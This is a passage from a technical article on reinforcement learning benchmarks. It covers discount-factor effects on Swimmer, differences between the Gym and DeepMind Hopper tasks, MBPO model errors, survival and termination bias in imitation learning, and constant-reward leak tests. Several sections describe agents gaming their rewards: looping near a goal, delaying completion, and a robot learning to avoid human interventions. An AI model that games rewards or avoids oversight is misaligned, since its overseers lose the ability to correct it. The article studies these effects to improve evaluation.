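An agent that trains with γ = 0.99 and learns to lunge has found the better policy for its training objective. The benchmark scores it on a different objective, under which it gets a third of what it could have got. Franceschetti and colleagues likewise point out that the algorithms trained on the real Swimmer did optimise the objective their users had set.

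With the discount factor γ at 0.9999, TRPO, SAC, Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3) and Truncated Quantile Critics (TQC) all scored above 300, though two of them were somewhat unstable. Franceschetti and colleagues plot no runs at 0.99 with all other settings unchanged, so the learning curves alone don't isolate the effect of γ. Stronger evidence comes from the discounted rewards they added up for recorded behaviours. Throwing the tail earned a higher total than swimming at 0.99 but a lower one at 0.99999.

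A second fix leaves the discount factor alone. Swimmer's reward depends on the speed of the neck, the joint nearest the front, and throwing the tail forward jerks the neck forward too. Measuring speed at the head instead makes this trick much less rewarding and removes the problem. The success of both fixes supports the explanation, but they are not interchangeable when comparing scores, because moving the sensor changes the true reward and so creates a different task, whereas changing γ only changes the algorithm's settings.

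These results undermine a common comparison between reinforcement learning and direct policy search on Swimmer. Franceschetti and colleagues list nine papers that compare or combine the two methods, and three on reinforcement learning alone. They think readers should disregard the reinforcement learning results on Swimmer in all twelve. The gap between the two methods in those papers was real, but it came from an adjustable setting.

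The same value of γ does less harm on HalfCheetah, probably because a fast start there doesn't prevent the robot from running fast later. Similar behaviour then gives a high sum of rewards with or without discounting. An experimenter can check this on any task by computing both sums for a few recorded policies and comparing the two rankings.

### Hopper: what differs between the two versions

Comparing the two versions of Hopper helps show which features of a task change a ranking. Switching off early termination on the Gym version hurt MBPO but not ALM, yet neither earned any reward on the DeepMind version, so early termination cannot be the only feature that matters. Voelcker and colleagues point to a combination of rules in the DeepMind version, where a fallen robot earns no reward and the episode continues. A robot that falls at step 30 early in training therefore collects 970 steps of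 zero reward, which contain almost no information about how to improve. The Gym version without termination still rewards forward speed, so even a fallen robot can earn something by moving. Other algorithms also struggle on the DeepMind version, where the best scores that Voelcker and colleagues knew of as of 2024 were around 500 out of a possible 1,000.

Later work partly supports the objection that the two Hoppers simply have different bodies and observations. The DeepMind robot's observations include a contact sensor, whose reading jumps when the foot touches the ground. MBPO predicts each observation as a bell curve around a single value, which suits smooth quantities better than jumps. Once Barkley and Fridovich-Keil removed the sensor, their repaired version of MBPO matched SAC on hopper-stand, where the robot only has to stay upright, but it still did worse than SAC on hopper-hop,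 where the robot has to move forward.

The observations therefore explain the remaining failure on only one of the two tasks. Both tasks use the same robot, so the difference between them must come from the goal or the movements it requires.

In their earlier paper, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil compared the physical settings of the two suites. Gym's Hopper has more damping, which slows its joints, and more armature, the rotational inertia that the motors add, than DeepMind's. The two walkers have identical damping and armature, so those settings cannot explain why results differ between them. MBPO learned faster than SAC on Gym's walker but more slowly on DeepMind's, and ALM succeeded on Gym's walker but failed on DeepMind's.

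MBPO did reasonably well on both walkers, although only Gym's has early endings, so termination does not explain its walker results either. The suites also calculate motion differently, with Gym using shorter time steps and a more accurate method of numerical integration in the tasks that Barkley and Fridovich-Keil discuss. Nobody has yet changed these features one at a time, and Barkley and Fridovich-Keil conclude that no single feature accounts for the whole gap.

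The differences in bodies and observations are a good start on explaining why the results differ, but they do little to defend the original claims. The papers that introduced these algorithms presented them as general methods for learning control, and none limited its claim to robots without a contact sensor.

Voelcker and colleagues published pictures of eight of the 20 "skills" that DIAYN learned on the DeepMind Hopper. In almost all of them, the robot moved into a pose within the first 50 to 100 steps and held it for the rest of the episode. They argue that early termination was in effect an undocumented part of DIAYN.

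### Why a model-based method can win on one suite and fail on the other

MBPO differs from SAC only in its learned model, which by default supplies 95% of the data in each training batch. Any difference in performance must therefore come from the model's predictions or from how MBPO uses them, which makes MBPO convenient for studying how a benchmark can hide a flaw.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured the model's error as

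error = ‖prediction − truth‖ / ‖truth‖ × 100%,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of the list of predicted or true numbers. The error fell well below 25% on all six Gym tasks. On the DeepMind tasks where MBPO failed, it stayed above 25%, and on the two Hopper tasks it stayed above 100%. A model that predicted zero for everything would have an error of exactly 100%.

Replacing MBPO's learned model with the simulator itself, which makes no prediction errors, allowed MBPO to begin learning on tasks where it had failed completely. But it still did not learn faster than SAC on four of the six tasks tested, so removing the errors was not enough to restore the advantage it has over SAC on Gym.

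They also tried tuning, testing 174 combinations of settings in 441 runs on two DeepMind tasks, hopper-stand and humanoid-stand. No combination gave consistently good results. The best hopper-stand run in the main search briefly reached 93 points before collapsing, while SAC averages about 300 after the same amount of training. Because this and other remedies failed, they concluded that the gap was fundamental.

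In a paper ten months later, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil closed much of the gap and traced the failure to two design choices that the search had not varied.

One problem was the scale of the numbers that the model predicts. It learns to predict states and rewards together by minimising a single combined error. DeepMind's rewards lie between 0 and 1, while other quantities can be much larger. Suppose one quantity is typically about 10 and the reward about 0.1, and the model is wrong by 10% on both. With a simple squared error, the first mistake adds 1 to the total and the second adds 0.0001, so correcting the first reduces the error 10,000 times as much. On humanoid-stand, the model ended up predicting rewards close to zero whatever the robot did. Since most of the training data came from the model, MBPO learned to expect little reward from any action. Rescaling each predicted quantity to a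 similar range fixed the reward predictions.

The other was that MBPO's model predicts the change from one state to the next rather than the next state itself. This is standard practice and works well when states change slowly. On humanoid-stand, it made the model's predictions much more uncertain than on Gym's Walker2d. Predicting the next state directly reduced the uncertainty.

On the seven tasks where MBPO had failed, rescaling alone raised returns modestly, and direct prediction alone left them close to those of a random policy. With both changes, MBPO outperformed SAC on three humanoid and two quadruped tasks.

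The repaired version matched the original on the six Gym tasks, so a researcher who tested only on Gym would not have detected the flaws, however many seeds they ran. The flaws also affected M2AC and MACURA, two successors to MBPO, even though both discard predictions when the model is uncertain. On humanoid-stand, the only task on which Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested them, both failed with the original model and recovered with the repaired one.

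Like TD-MPC2, DreamerV3 has a learned model and succeeds on DeepMind's tasks. It trains on its own predictions, as MBPO does, and is among the most data-efficient algorithms on those tasks, though its developers did not test it on Gym. ALM failed on the same kind of tasks and did well once Barkley and Fridovich-Keil stopped it from training on predicted data. However, its model has a different design, and they have not shown that the two changes in the repair would also help ALM.

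One of their failed remedies shows why a baseline should get the same changes as the method it is compared with. Long training can make a neural network less able to learn, and periodically resetting parts of it can restore that ability. With such resets, MBPO beat ordinary SAC by a wide margin on both quadruped tasks, but SAC with the same resets did considerably better than MBPO on most tasks.

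### When the task itself has changed

Two scores on Walker2d may also differ because they come from different versions of the simulated robot. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, Gymnasium 1.0.0 introduced version 5 of the robot tasks on 8 October 2024. The Foundation recommends version 5 for new work and keeps version 4 for reproducing older results. Versions 2 and 3 moved to a separate package, Gymnasium-Robotics, in June 2025.

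How much the update matters depends on the task:

- **HalfCheetah.** The version history lists no change to the robot's physics or its reward, so scores from versions 4 and 5 should be comparable if the simulator is the same.
- **Hopper.** With the default settings an episode ends at the first unhealthy step, so the correction to the health bonus removes at most one point from an episode's score. It can still affect training, and the Farama Foundation reports that agents learn faster with it.
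- **Walker2d.** The health bonus changed in the same way. Version 5 also raised the right foot's friction from 0.9 to 1.9 to match the left, so the right foot slips less and takes more force to move.

Comparing a new method's version 5 scores with published version 4 scores is therefore reasonable on HalfCheetah but doubtful on Walker2d. The safe solution is to rerun the older method on version 5. Henderson and colleagues' scores are even less comparable, since they come from version 1, which ran on a much older release of the physics engine.

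Even the version number does not always identify the task. According to *Mujoco (gym)*, EnvPool, a library that runs many simulations at once, follows versions 4 and 5 but still accepts the older names. A program that requests a version 3 task from EnvPool will therefore run newer code than the name suggests.

The physics engine that a task runs on can also change. In Pusher, another Gymnasium task, a robot arm has to push an object. The task's designers had made the object lighter than air, which caused no obvious trouble until some errors in the MuJoCo engine were corrected in version 3. The Farama Foundation then had to block version 4 of Pusher from running on the new engine. If a paper gives the task's full name, the library and the version of the physics engine, readers can check for such problems.

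### Newer algorithms

The algorithms that Henderson and colleagues tested are no longer the strongest. According to the Farama Foundation, TD3 and SAC can solve even the most complex of Gym's robot tasks. But even with newer algorithms, rankings still depend on the benchmark.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil give two examples from 2025. MR.Q, designed as a general-purpose algorithm, was the strongest overall in its developers' continuous control tests, but it lost to the older TD7 on the Gym tasks. DreamerV3 did better than MR.Q on Atari games, though only with a model 40 times as large. The second example, CrossQ, was brittle on the DeepMind tasks and did not improve with more computing power, but controlling the size of the network's weights made it reliable.

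MR.Q's case is a milder version of the 2017 reversal. The algorithm that is best on average across many tasks can still be the wrong choice for a particular group of them. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil therefore think researchers should record which properties of a task make which algorithms fail. Researchers already know one such property for TD3, which works well when rewards are frequent and fails when they are rare, unless the researcher adds Hindsight Experience Replay, which treats whatever state the agent reached as if it had been the goal. Someone with a new task can check how often it gives a reward before choosing TD3, which is more useful to them than TD3's average benchmark score.

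## Checking whether the end of an episode gives the reward away

Early termination causes a further problem in reward learning, because an agent that never sees the true reward can still observe when its episodes end. Hopper's designers made episodes end when the robot falls because they wanted it to stay upright. A method that is supposed to learn this goal from demonstrations or comparisons therefore gets part of it from the simulator.

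Even with a constant reward, the return can depend on when the episode ends. If the agent receives +1 on every step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, a Hopper that falls at step 50 has a return of (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) / (1 − 0.99) = 39.5.

| Behaviour | Return with +1 per step | Return with −1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper falls at step 10 | 9.6 | −9.6 |
| Hopper falls at step 50 | 39.5 | −39.5 |
| Hopper stays up for 1,000 steps | 100 | −100 |
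| HalfCheetah, any behaviour | 100 | −100 |

A Hopper agent given a constant reward of +1 per step learns to stay up, and one given −1 learns to fall as early as it can, even though neither reward contains any information about hopping. Staying up also earns Hopper's health bonus, so the +1 agent gets a respectable true return. On HalfCheetah, every policy gets the same return from a constant reward, so the agent learns nothing.

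The sign of the reward matters because counting nothing after a termination is equivalent to giving a reward of zero on every later step. This favors long episodes when rewards are positive and short ones when they are negative. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) call these preferences survival bias and termination bias, respectively.

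### Rewards with a built-in sign

Learned rewards are rarely constant, but many are always positive or always negative. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) traced both biases in adversarial imitation learning to this property. The best-known such method, Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), often uses the reward −log(1 − D), which is positive whatever the classifier has learned. This suits Hopper, but on a task where the agent should reach a goal quickly, it can earn more by delaying.

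Their example has two ordinary states, s₁ and s₂, and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes from s₁ to s₂ and then to the goal. Another policy goes from s₁ to s₂, back to s₁, to s₂ again, and only then to the goal. Let r₁ be the learned reward for moving from s₁ to s₂, and r₂ the reward for moving from s₂ to the goal. The expert never moves back from s₂ to s₁, so a fully trained classifier gives that step a reward of about zero. The returns are

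expert: r₁ + γr₂

detour: r₁ + 0 + γ²r₁ + γ³r₂

The expert's route has the higher return only if γ²r₁ + γ³r₂ < γr₂. Subtracting γ³r₂ from both sides and dividing by γ² gives

r₁ < ((1 − γ²) / γ) × r₂.

At γ = 0.99, the factor in front of r₂ is 0.0199 / 0.99, or 0.0201, so r₁ would have to be at most about 2% of r₂.

The actual rewards are far from that. Moving from s₁ to s₂ is half of the expert's steps and half of the detour's, so the best classifier outputs D = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. Moving to the goal is half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the detour's, so D = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. In natural logarithms, the rewards are r₁ = 0.69 and r₂ = 1.10. (Kostrikov and colleagues report 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms with the same ratio.) So r₁ is 63% of r₂, and the detour earns 2.44 against the expert's 1.78. The expert's route would earn more only with a discount factor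 below about 0.73. These values already assume a classifier fully trained against the detour, so training it longer would not remove the incentive to take the detour.

Jena and colleagues consider an agent that stops just short of the goal and loops there forever. If the expert's action always earns R and any other action earns zero, finishing gives R. Looping gives zero and R on alternate steps, starting with zero, for a discounted total of γR / (1 − γ²), or about 50R at γ = 0.99. Looping gives a higher return than finishing whenever γ is above 0.618, and almost everyone uses a higher value than that.

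The reward log D has the opposite fault. It is negative at every step, so the agent learns to end the episode quickly. This helps in a race to a goal but encourages falling over on Hopper. AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), can take either sign. But early in training, the classifier easily recognises the untrained policy's behaviour, so D is low and most rewards are negative. According to Kostrikov and colleagues, agents often learn at this stage to end their episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

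They also ran a Hopper experiment similar to the constant-reward calculation above. They gave GAIL an untrained classifier that output 0.5 for every state and action, so the reward, −log(1 − D), was always 0.69. With no demonstrations and no reward learning, the agent reached a true return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's. It did better than behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's actions from demonstrations. But a Hopper also gets about 1,000 for standing still, so the agent may have learned little more than how to balance.

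### A reward for the state after the end

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to stop treating everything after the end as worth zero. Their algorithm, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), adds an artificial "absorbing" state that the agent enters when an episode terminates and never leaves. An extra number in the observation marks this state, and all the other numbers are zero. The classifier sees the absorbing state in the expert's data and in the policy's data, and learns a reward rₐ for it as for any other state. The return from the last real step onwards becomes

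r + γrₐ + γ²rₐ + … = r + γrₐ / (1 − γ),

which is r + 99rₐ at γ = 0.99. (DAC estimates this sum step by step, because the closed formula was much less stable in practice.) On Hopper a good expert does not fall, so only the policy's data contain the absorbing state. The classifier then gives it a low reward, and falling becomes expensive. In a reaching task every successful demonstration ends in the absorbing state, so finishing becomes attractive.

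The clearest results come from two tasks in which a simulated Kuka robot arm must reach a block or push one block next to another as fast as possible. People recorded the demonstrations in virtual reality. With the reward −log(1 − D) and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely even with 600 demonstrations, while DAC quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

With four demonstrations, DAC beat GAIL on every MuJoCo robot task within a million steps, and on average it needed about a tenth as much experience. This comparison is weaker evidence about termination, because DAC also replaces GAIL's training algorithm with TD3, which reuses old experience and probably accounts for much of the faster learning.

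Jena and colleagues object that DAC has only one absorbing state, while many tasks can end in several ways. If a robot's episode ends both when it picks up a glass and when it breaks the glass, both endings lead to the same state and the same large reward. They tested this on five small grid worlds. Two of them end only when the agent reaches the goal. In Empty it walks to a square, and in DoorKey it must first find a key and unlock a door. The other three can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode either way. In DistShift, the agent can reach the goal or step into lava. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent succeeded, over three seeds with 20 episodes each.

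| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant +0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

DAC's 0.26 on GoToDoor is about what an agent would get by opening one of the four doors at random, as expected if the objection is right. The sample is small, and Jena and colleagues compared against their own version of DAC, which does not reuse old experience. They also point out that adding an absorbing state requires modifying the environment, which isn't always possible.

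An agent that received a reward of −0.69 on every step, with no demonstrations, solved Empty every time and DistShift in 65% of episodes. DAC's 0.76 on DistShift is therefore only slightly better than the result from a reward with no information about where the goal is.

The best row is for log D − log(1 − D), which Jena and colleagues call a neutral reward because it can be positive or negative. In their idealised argument, the expert's action earns R and any other action earns −R. Looping beside the goal then gives −R + γR − γ²R + …, or about −R/2. Leaving by a wrong exit gives −R and finishing gives R, so finishing is better than either.

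The argument assumes a classifier that already rewards the right actions, and an untrained policy seldom takes those actions. In *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, Wang (2021) tested the neutral reward and seven others on common simulated robots, using GAIL with PPO and five demonstrations. The table shows results for five of the eight rewards, with scores normalised so that the expert gets 1.

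| Reward | HalfCheetah | Reacher | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), always positive | 1.10 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| log D, always negative | 1.10 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| log D − log(1 − D), neutral | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| D, from 0 to 1 | 1.10 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 0.90 |
| e to the power D, from 1 to 2.7 | 1.11 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.70 |

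All eight rewards worked about equally well on HalfCheetah and on Reacher, an arm task, both of which have fixed-length episodes. On the four tasks where a fall ends the episode, the choice of reward formula could decide whether the agent matched the expert or learned nothing. A researcher who tested only on HalfCheetah would have concluded that the formula doesn't matter. Results from Hopper alone would have made the neutral reward look useless, though it was the best on the grid worlds.

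The last two rows nearly isolate the effect of adding a constant to the reward. Both rewards rise with D, but e to the power D is never below 1, so it behaves roughly like D plus a bonus of 1 for every step survived. This bonus made no difference on HalfCheetah but nearly halved the score on Hopper. Wang similarly suspects that a reward of at least 1 for behaviour unlike the expert's harms early training.

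Wang concludes that survival bias may be less widespread than people imagined, and termination bias more common. That conclusion depends on the six tasks chosen, none of which rewards an agent for ending its episode early. The training algorithm also matters, since the neutral reward did poorly on BipedalWalker with PPO but very well with TD3.

### Making all episodes the same length

Even after the sign of the reward is corrected, the end of an episode still gives information about the reward. The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of reward and imitation learning methods, warns about this under the heading "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful" (the horizon is the length of an episode). It argues that DAC's correction only lets all algorithms exploit the leaked information equally well. On simple tasks such as CartPole, where the agent balances a pole and the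 episode ends when the pole drops, a method only has to learn the sign of the reward. The documentation recommends testing only on episodes of fixed length.

By default, the library raises an error if someone trains GAIL, AIRL or a preference-based method on a task whose episodes vary in length. Users can switch the check off, and the documentation lists cases where this may be reasonable. One is studying the bias itself. Another is training on a task whose goal is much more complex than its ending, such as a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube and whose episode ends if it falls. The ending still helps in that case, so the documentation says researchers should disclose it prominently.

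*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) took this precaution before the library existed. The researchers removed all variable-length episodes from their experiments because the endings carried information about the task. Instead of ending an episode when a simulated robot fell, they added a penalty to the true reward, and the agent had to learn this penalty from comparisons. On Atari games, they hid lost lives and the ends of games from the agent and blanked out the score on the screen.

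In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) met the same problem with agents that receive no reward from the task and seek out whatever they can't yet predict. They noted that in some Atari games, including Breakout, an agent can get a high score if its only reward is +1 for each step it stays alive. They therefore removed the end-of-episode signal, so that dying was just another transition, back to the start of the game. Their agents still avoided dying, apparently because the start was familiar and offered little new. Burda and colleagues say earlier experiments without task rewards neglected the effect of the end-of-episode signal, which makes it hard to know how much of those agents' success came from curiosity.

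The Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications (seals) provides ready-made tasks with fixed-length episodes. *imitation* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022) describes two changes that seals makes to the MuJoCo robot tasks. Episodes in Hopper, Walker2d and Ant no longer end when the robot is unhealthy. Observations in all the tasks also include the robot's position, which the ordinary versions omit by default, because a learned reward can't measure forward movement properly without it. HalfCheetah and Swimmer needed only the second change.

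For other tasks, seals' *Utilities* include a wrapper, which is code around the environment that replaces termination with an absorbing state. Once the original task ends, the wrapper ignores the agent's actions and returns the same observation and a fixed reward until time runs out. Seals also gives Atari games a constant length, although most of them still show the score on the screen.

GAIL passed this stricter test. On the fixed-length tasks, Gleave and colleagues measured its mean return over five seeds as 2,671 on Hopper (expert: 2,631) and 2,643 on Walker2d (expert: 2,673). A constant reward could not have produced those scores, so GAIL can learn to hop from demonstrations even though the sign of its reward is fixed. AIRL matched the expert on Hopper and HalfCheetah but reached only 722 on Walker2d, and on Ant it scored closer to a random policy than to the expert.

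Training on fixed-length tasks is usually slower because the agent doesn't restart after each fall, and the scores can't be compared with those on the standard versions.

A high normalised score may also mean only that the agent matched a poor expert. In imitation's *Benchmark Summary*, GAIL has a normalised score of 0.94 on a later seals version of Hopper, but its raw score is only 187. The figures imply that the expert itself earned about 204, less than a tenth of the expert's return in the 2022 results.

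### Small tasks that isolate one fault

When a method fails on a robot task, the result seldom shows why. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built a set of very small tasks that each test one ability or one known fault, much as programmers test single functions of a program. They ran common methods with 15 seeds per task, mostly on default settings.

Two of the tasks, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, test for the biases described above. The agent can move back and forth between two states until the 10-step limit, or enter a third state that ends the episode. The reward for each step is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode immediately.

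Freire and colleagues tried three public implementations of GAIL. Those from the imitation and Stable Baselines libraries matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third, from code released by AIRL's first author, did the reverse. GAIL could therefore have been a strong or a weak baseline on Hopper, depending on the implementation.

On both tasks, preference-based learning matched the expert with some seeds and a random policy with others. The implementation compared stretches of equal length and ignored how episodes ended. Since every step has the same true reward, every comparison was a tie and the method learned nothing about the reward's sign. Each agent kept its network's initial reward, which in some cases had the right sign by chance. This is an example of how the Bradley–Terry model leaves the reward's zero point undetermined.

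The other tasks test for different problems.

| Task | What it tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | A shortcut that sometimes leads to disaster | An older method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, did badly; its causal version, designed for random transitions, did well |
| Branching | Finding one correct sequence of ten choices | Preference-based learning often failed to find the goal; methods with demonstrations mostly did well |
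| NoisyObs | Ignoring 20 irrelevant numbers | Behavioural cloning was close to optimal |
| Parabola | Continuous actions | One implementation of AIRL came close to the expert; another was worse than random |
| LargestSum | An observation of 50 numbers | Behavioural cloning matched the expert; most methods did not |
| InitShift | A start the expert never visited | Only preference-based learning succeeded |
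| ProcGoal | Reaching goals in new positions | Behavioural cloning matched the expert; most others scored lower and varied widely |
| Sort | Sorting a list by swaps | Behavioural cloning failed; most others did reasonably well |

No method was best on every task, and on most tasks behavioural cloning performed either close to the expert or close to random. A method that passes every task may still not work on a large robot, but failing EarlyTerm+ or EarlyTerm− is a strong reason to doubt its scores on any task that ends early.

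### Early endings in recent work

Researchers were still dealing with early endings in 2026. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) discusses robot manipulation tasks whose episodes end at success. If the learned rewards are positive, agents avoid finishing the task so that they can keep collecting reward. The paper describes subtracting an upper bound on the learned reward to make the reward negative at every step. This works if success is the only way to end an episode, which the researcher has to know in advance. An always-negative reward would be wrong for Hopper.

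In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert can stop a robot that is about to make a mistake, and the robot should learn from these interventions while staying close to its existing policy. When the researchers treated each stop as a termination, the robot learned to avoid interventions even with the added reward for interventions set to zero, because a stop cut off all the other rewards it could still have collected. This loss outweighed everything else, and the robot's success rate collapsed. The researchers now treat a stop as a truncation.

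Termination can also be a legitimate source of information. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) deliberately uses it as a one-bit failure signal to teach robots to reach goals safely. This is not a leak, because the paper presents the ending as part of the agent's training data. The problem arises when a paper credits demonstrations or preferences for what the agent learned from the ending.

These three papers are too few to show how common terminating tasks are in current reward learning research. A reader should check which tasks each paper uses and whether they are the versions with early endings.

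### Running the test

The constant-reward test requires no human data and only a small change to the code:

1. Train a policy with the learned reward as usual, and record its true return.
2. Replace the learned reward with +1 on every step. Keep the training algorithm, its settings, the number of steps and the number of seeds the same.
3. Do the same with −1.
4. Report both true returns next to the learned reward's, on the same normalised scale, with the score of an untrained policy for reference.

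The constant should be about as large as a typical learned reward, because some algorithms, including SAC, add a bonus for acting randomly that might outweigh a very small constant. DAC and similar methods also need their usual end-of-episode rule switched off for this test, because a constant that continues after termination gives every policy the same return.

Suppose a new method scores 0.80 on Hopper. If the +1 agent scores 0.33, roughly what Kostrikov and colleagues' untrained classifier achieved, the new method has learned something a constant reward can't provide, but its score should be compared with 0.33, not zero. If the +1 agent scores 0.78, there is almost no evidence that the method learned a reward. On HalfCheetah, neither constant should do better than an untrained policy. If one does, the code is probably ending episodes early or adding some other reward.

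A low score for both constants does not rule out a leak. In RedBlueDoors, both constants scored zero, yet the ending could still help an agent whose learned reward had already led it to the doors. A stronger check is to train on the learned reward in both the ordinary task and a fixed-length version. The experimenter should also train on the true reward in both versions, since removing the early endings can make a task harder for any agent. If the score in the fixed-length version drops sharply with the learned reward but not with the true reward, the method was relying on the endings.

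## Checking whether a wrong reward would do as well

An offline agent never acts in the simulator during training, so it cannot learn from its own falls. It can still learn a lot from its dataset without any reward. If a skilled policy collected the data, an agent that copies the recorded actions will be skilled too. A reward learning method tested on such data will look successful even if the reward it learned is useless.

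Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how often this happens. They were developing a method that learns a reward from comparisons between stored stretches of behaviour and then trains a policy offline, and they needed datasets on which the learned reward would matter. On each of 17 D4RL datasets, they trained one policy with the true rewards, one with every reward replaced by zero, and one with every reward replaced by the dataset's average. They then calculated

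degradation = max(true − best, 0) / (true − worst) × 100%.

Here "true" is the return of the policy trained on the true reward. "Best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest returns among the zero-reward policy, the average-reward policy and a policy that acts at random.

On halfcheetah-medium, the true reward gave a return of 4,096.0, the average reward 3,984.4 and the zero reward 3,898.3, while the random policy got −285.8. The degradation is (4,096.0 − 3,984.4) / (4,096.0 + 285.8), or 2.5%, so replacing the true reward barely lowered the return. In maze2d-umaze, where a ball has to reach a fixed target, the returns were 104.4, 56.5, 55.0 and 49.5, in the same order. The degradation is 47.9 / 54.9, or about 87%. The maze data show a ball travelling between random places, so a policy that copies them does not head for any particular target.

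Shin and colleagues kept the five datasets with a degradation above 20%: maze2d-umaze, maze2d-medium, flow-merge-random (traffic joining a motorway), halfcheetah-random and kitchen-complete (a robot arm that operates kitchen objects). None of the five Hopper datasets exceeded 1.2%.

The selection changes how to read the scores of their own method. The table shows the scores of its main variant, on a scale where the true reward gives 100 and a random policy gives 0. The last column shows the raw returns for the zero and average rewards, converted to the same scale.

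| Dataset | Learned reward | Better of zero and average reward |
|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 93.5 | 12.8 |
| maze2d-medium | 86.4 | −11.5 |
| halfcheetah-random | 113.7 | 80.0 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 103.0 | 97.5 |
| hopper-medium | 93.6 | 103.6 |

On hopper-medium, a constant reward beat the method's score of 93.6, which would look like a success in most papers. But nearly the same score on maze2d-umaze is good evidence that the method learned something about the goal.

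### How much the selection depends on the algorithm

The main results come from a single offline algorithm, Advantage-Weighted Regression (AWR), with three seeds per score. Some of the selected datasets are therefore doubtful. The printed returns for halfcheetah-random give a degradation of 19.98%, which reaches the 20% cut-off only by rounding. The policy trained on that dataset with the true reward also got a return of just 11, about what a HalfCheetah gets for lying still. For kitchen-mixed, which was not selected, the printed returns (0.3 with the true reward and 0.5 with the average) imply a degradation of zero, but the table gives 16.7%.

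Degradation can also be low because the algorithm failed with every reward. On halfcheetah-expert, AWR scored 467.8 with the true reward, far below its 4,096.0 on halfcheetah-medium, although the expert's data should be better. The 0% degradation there is therefore little evidence of whether the dataset needs a reward.

Shin and colleagues provide better evidence in an appendix, where they repeated the check with three other algorithms. One of them, Bootstrapping Error Accumulation Reduction (BEAR), did learn on halfcheetah-expert, with a return of 11,329 from the true reward and 11,269 from the average reward. So the original conclusion about expert data holds, though AWR's result could not have established it.

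On other datasets, the result depends on the algorithm. Replacing the reward on halfcheetah-medium-replay reduced AWR's return by 4.6%, but it reduced the return of Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) by 79.6%. The appendix divides by the size of the true-reward return alone, but the original formula would still give 73% for CQL. Kitchen-complete, one of the five selected datasets, falls below the cut-off with all three other algorithms. A researcher who uses the selection with a different algorithm should therefore repeat the check.

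AWR's design explains some of its results. It imitates the actions in the dataset, weighting each by

exp((R − V(s)) / β),

where R is the return that followed the action, V(s) is the return expected from that state, and β controls how strongly the weights differ. If all rewards are zero, R and V(s) are zero and every action gets a weight of 1. AWR then becomes behavioural cloning.

A positive constant does the same if all episodes have the same length. If some episodes end early, the longer ones have higher returns and AWR copies them more. Shin and colleagues point out that this leaks information about the task, much as a constant reward does in online training. Their results fit this explanation, since the average reward beat the zero reward on all five Hopper datasets but only three of the five HalfCheetah datasets.

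### Why pessimistic algorithms avoid falling

Imitation cannot explain every result, because policies trained on wrong rewards sometimes do much better than the data. To find out why, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents, including those used for tuning. They tested five algorithms: Adversarially Trained Actor Critic (ATAC), PSPI, Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), CQL and Decision Transformer. They used the true reward, a zero reward, a random reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed.

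Their explanation starts with the pessimism of many offline algorithms, which assume that whatever lies outside the data is bad. They assume this because an offline algorithm cannot try out an action that is missing from its dataset, so it cannot correct an estimate that is too high. Trajectories in a Hopper dataset end when the agent falls, so falling takes the agent outside the data, and these algorithms treat it as bad.

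An invented example shows what this does to the returns. Suppose a pessimistic algorithm expects −2 on every step after leaving the data, or twice the worst reward in the dataset if that is lower. (The settings for ATAC and PSPI allow value estimates this low.) An ordinary algorithm counts nothing after a fall. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a time limit far enough away to ignore, the returns are:

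| Reward per step in the data | Ordinary: falls at step 50 | Ordinary: stays up | Pessimistic: falls at step 50 | Pessimistic: stays up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | −121 | 0 |
| Random, 0.5 on average | 20 | 50 | −101 | 50 |
| Reversed, −3 | −118 | −300 | −482 | −300 |

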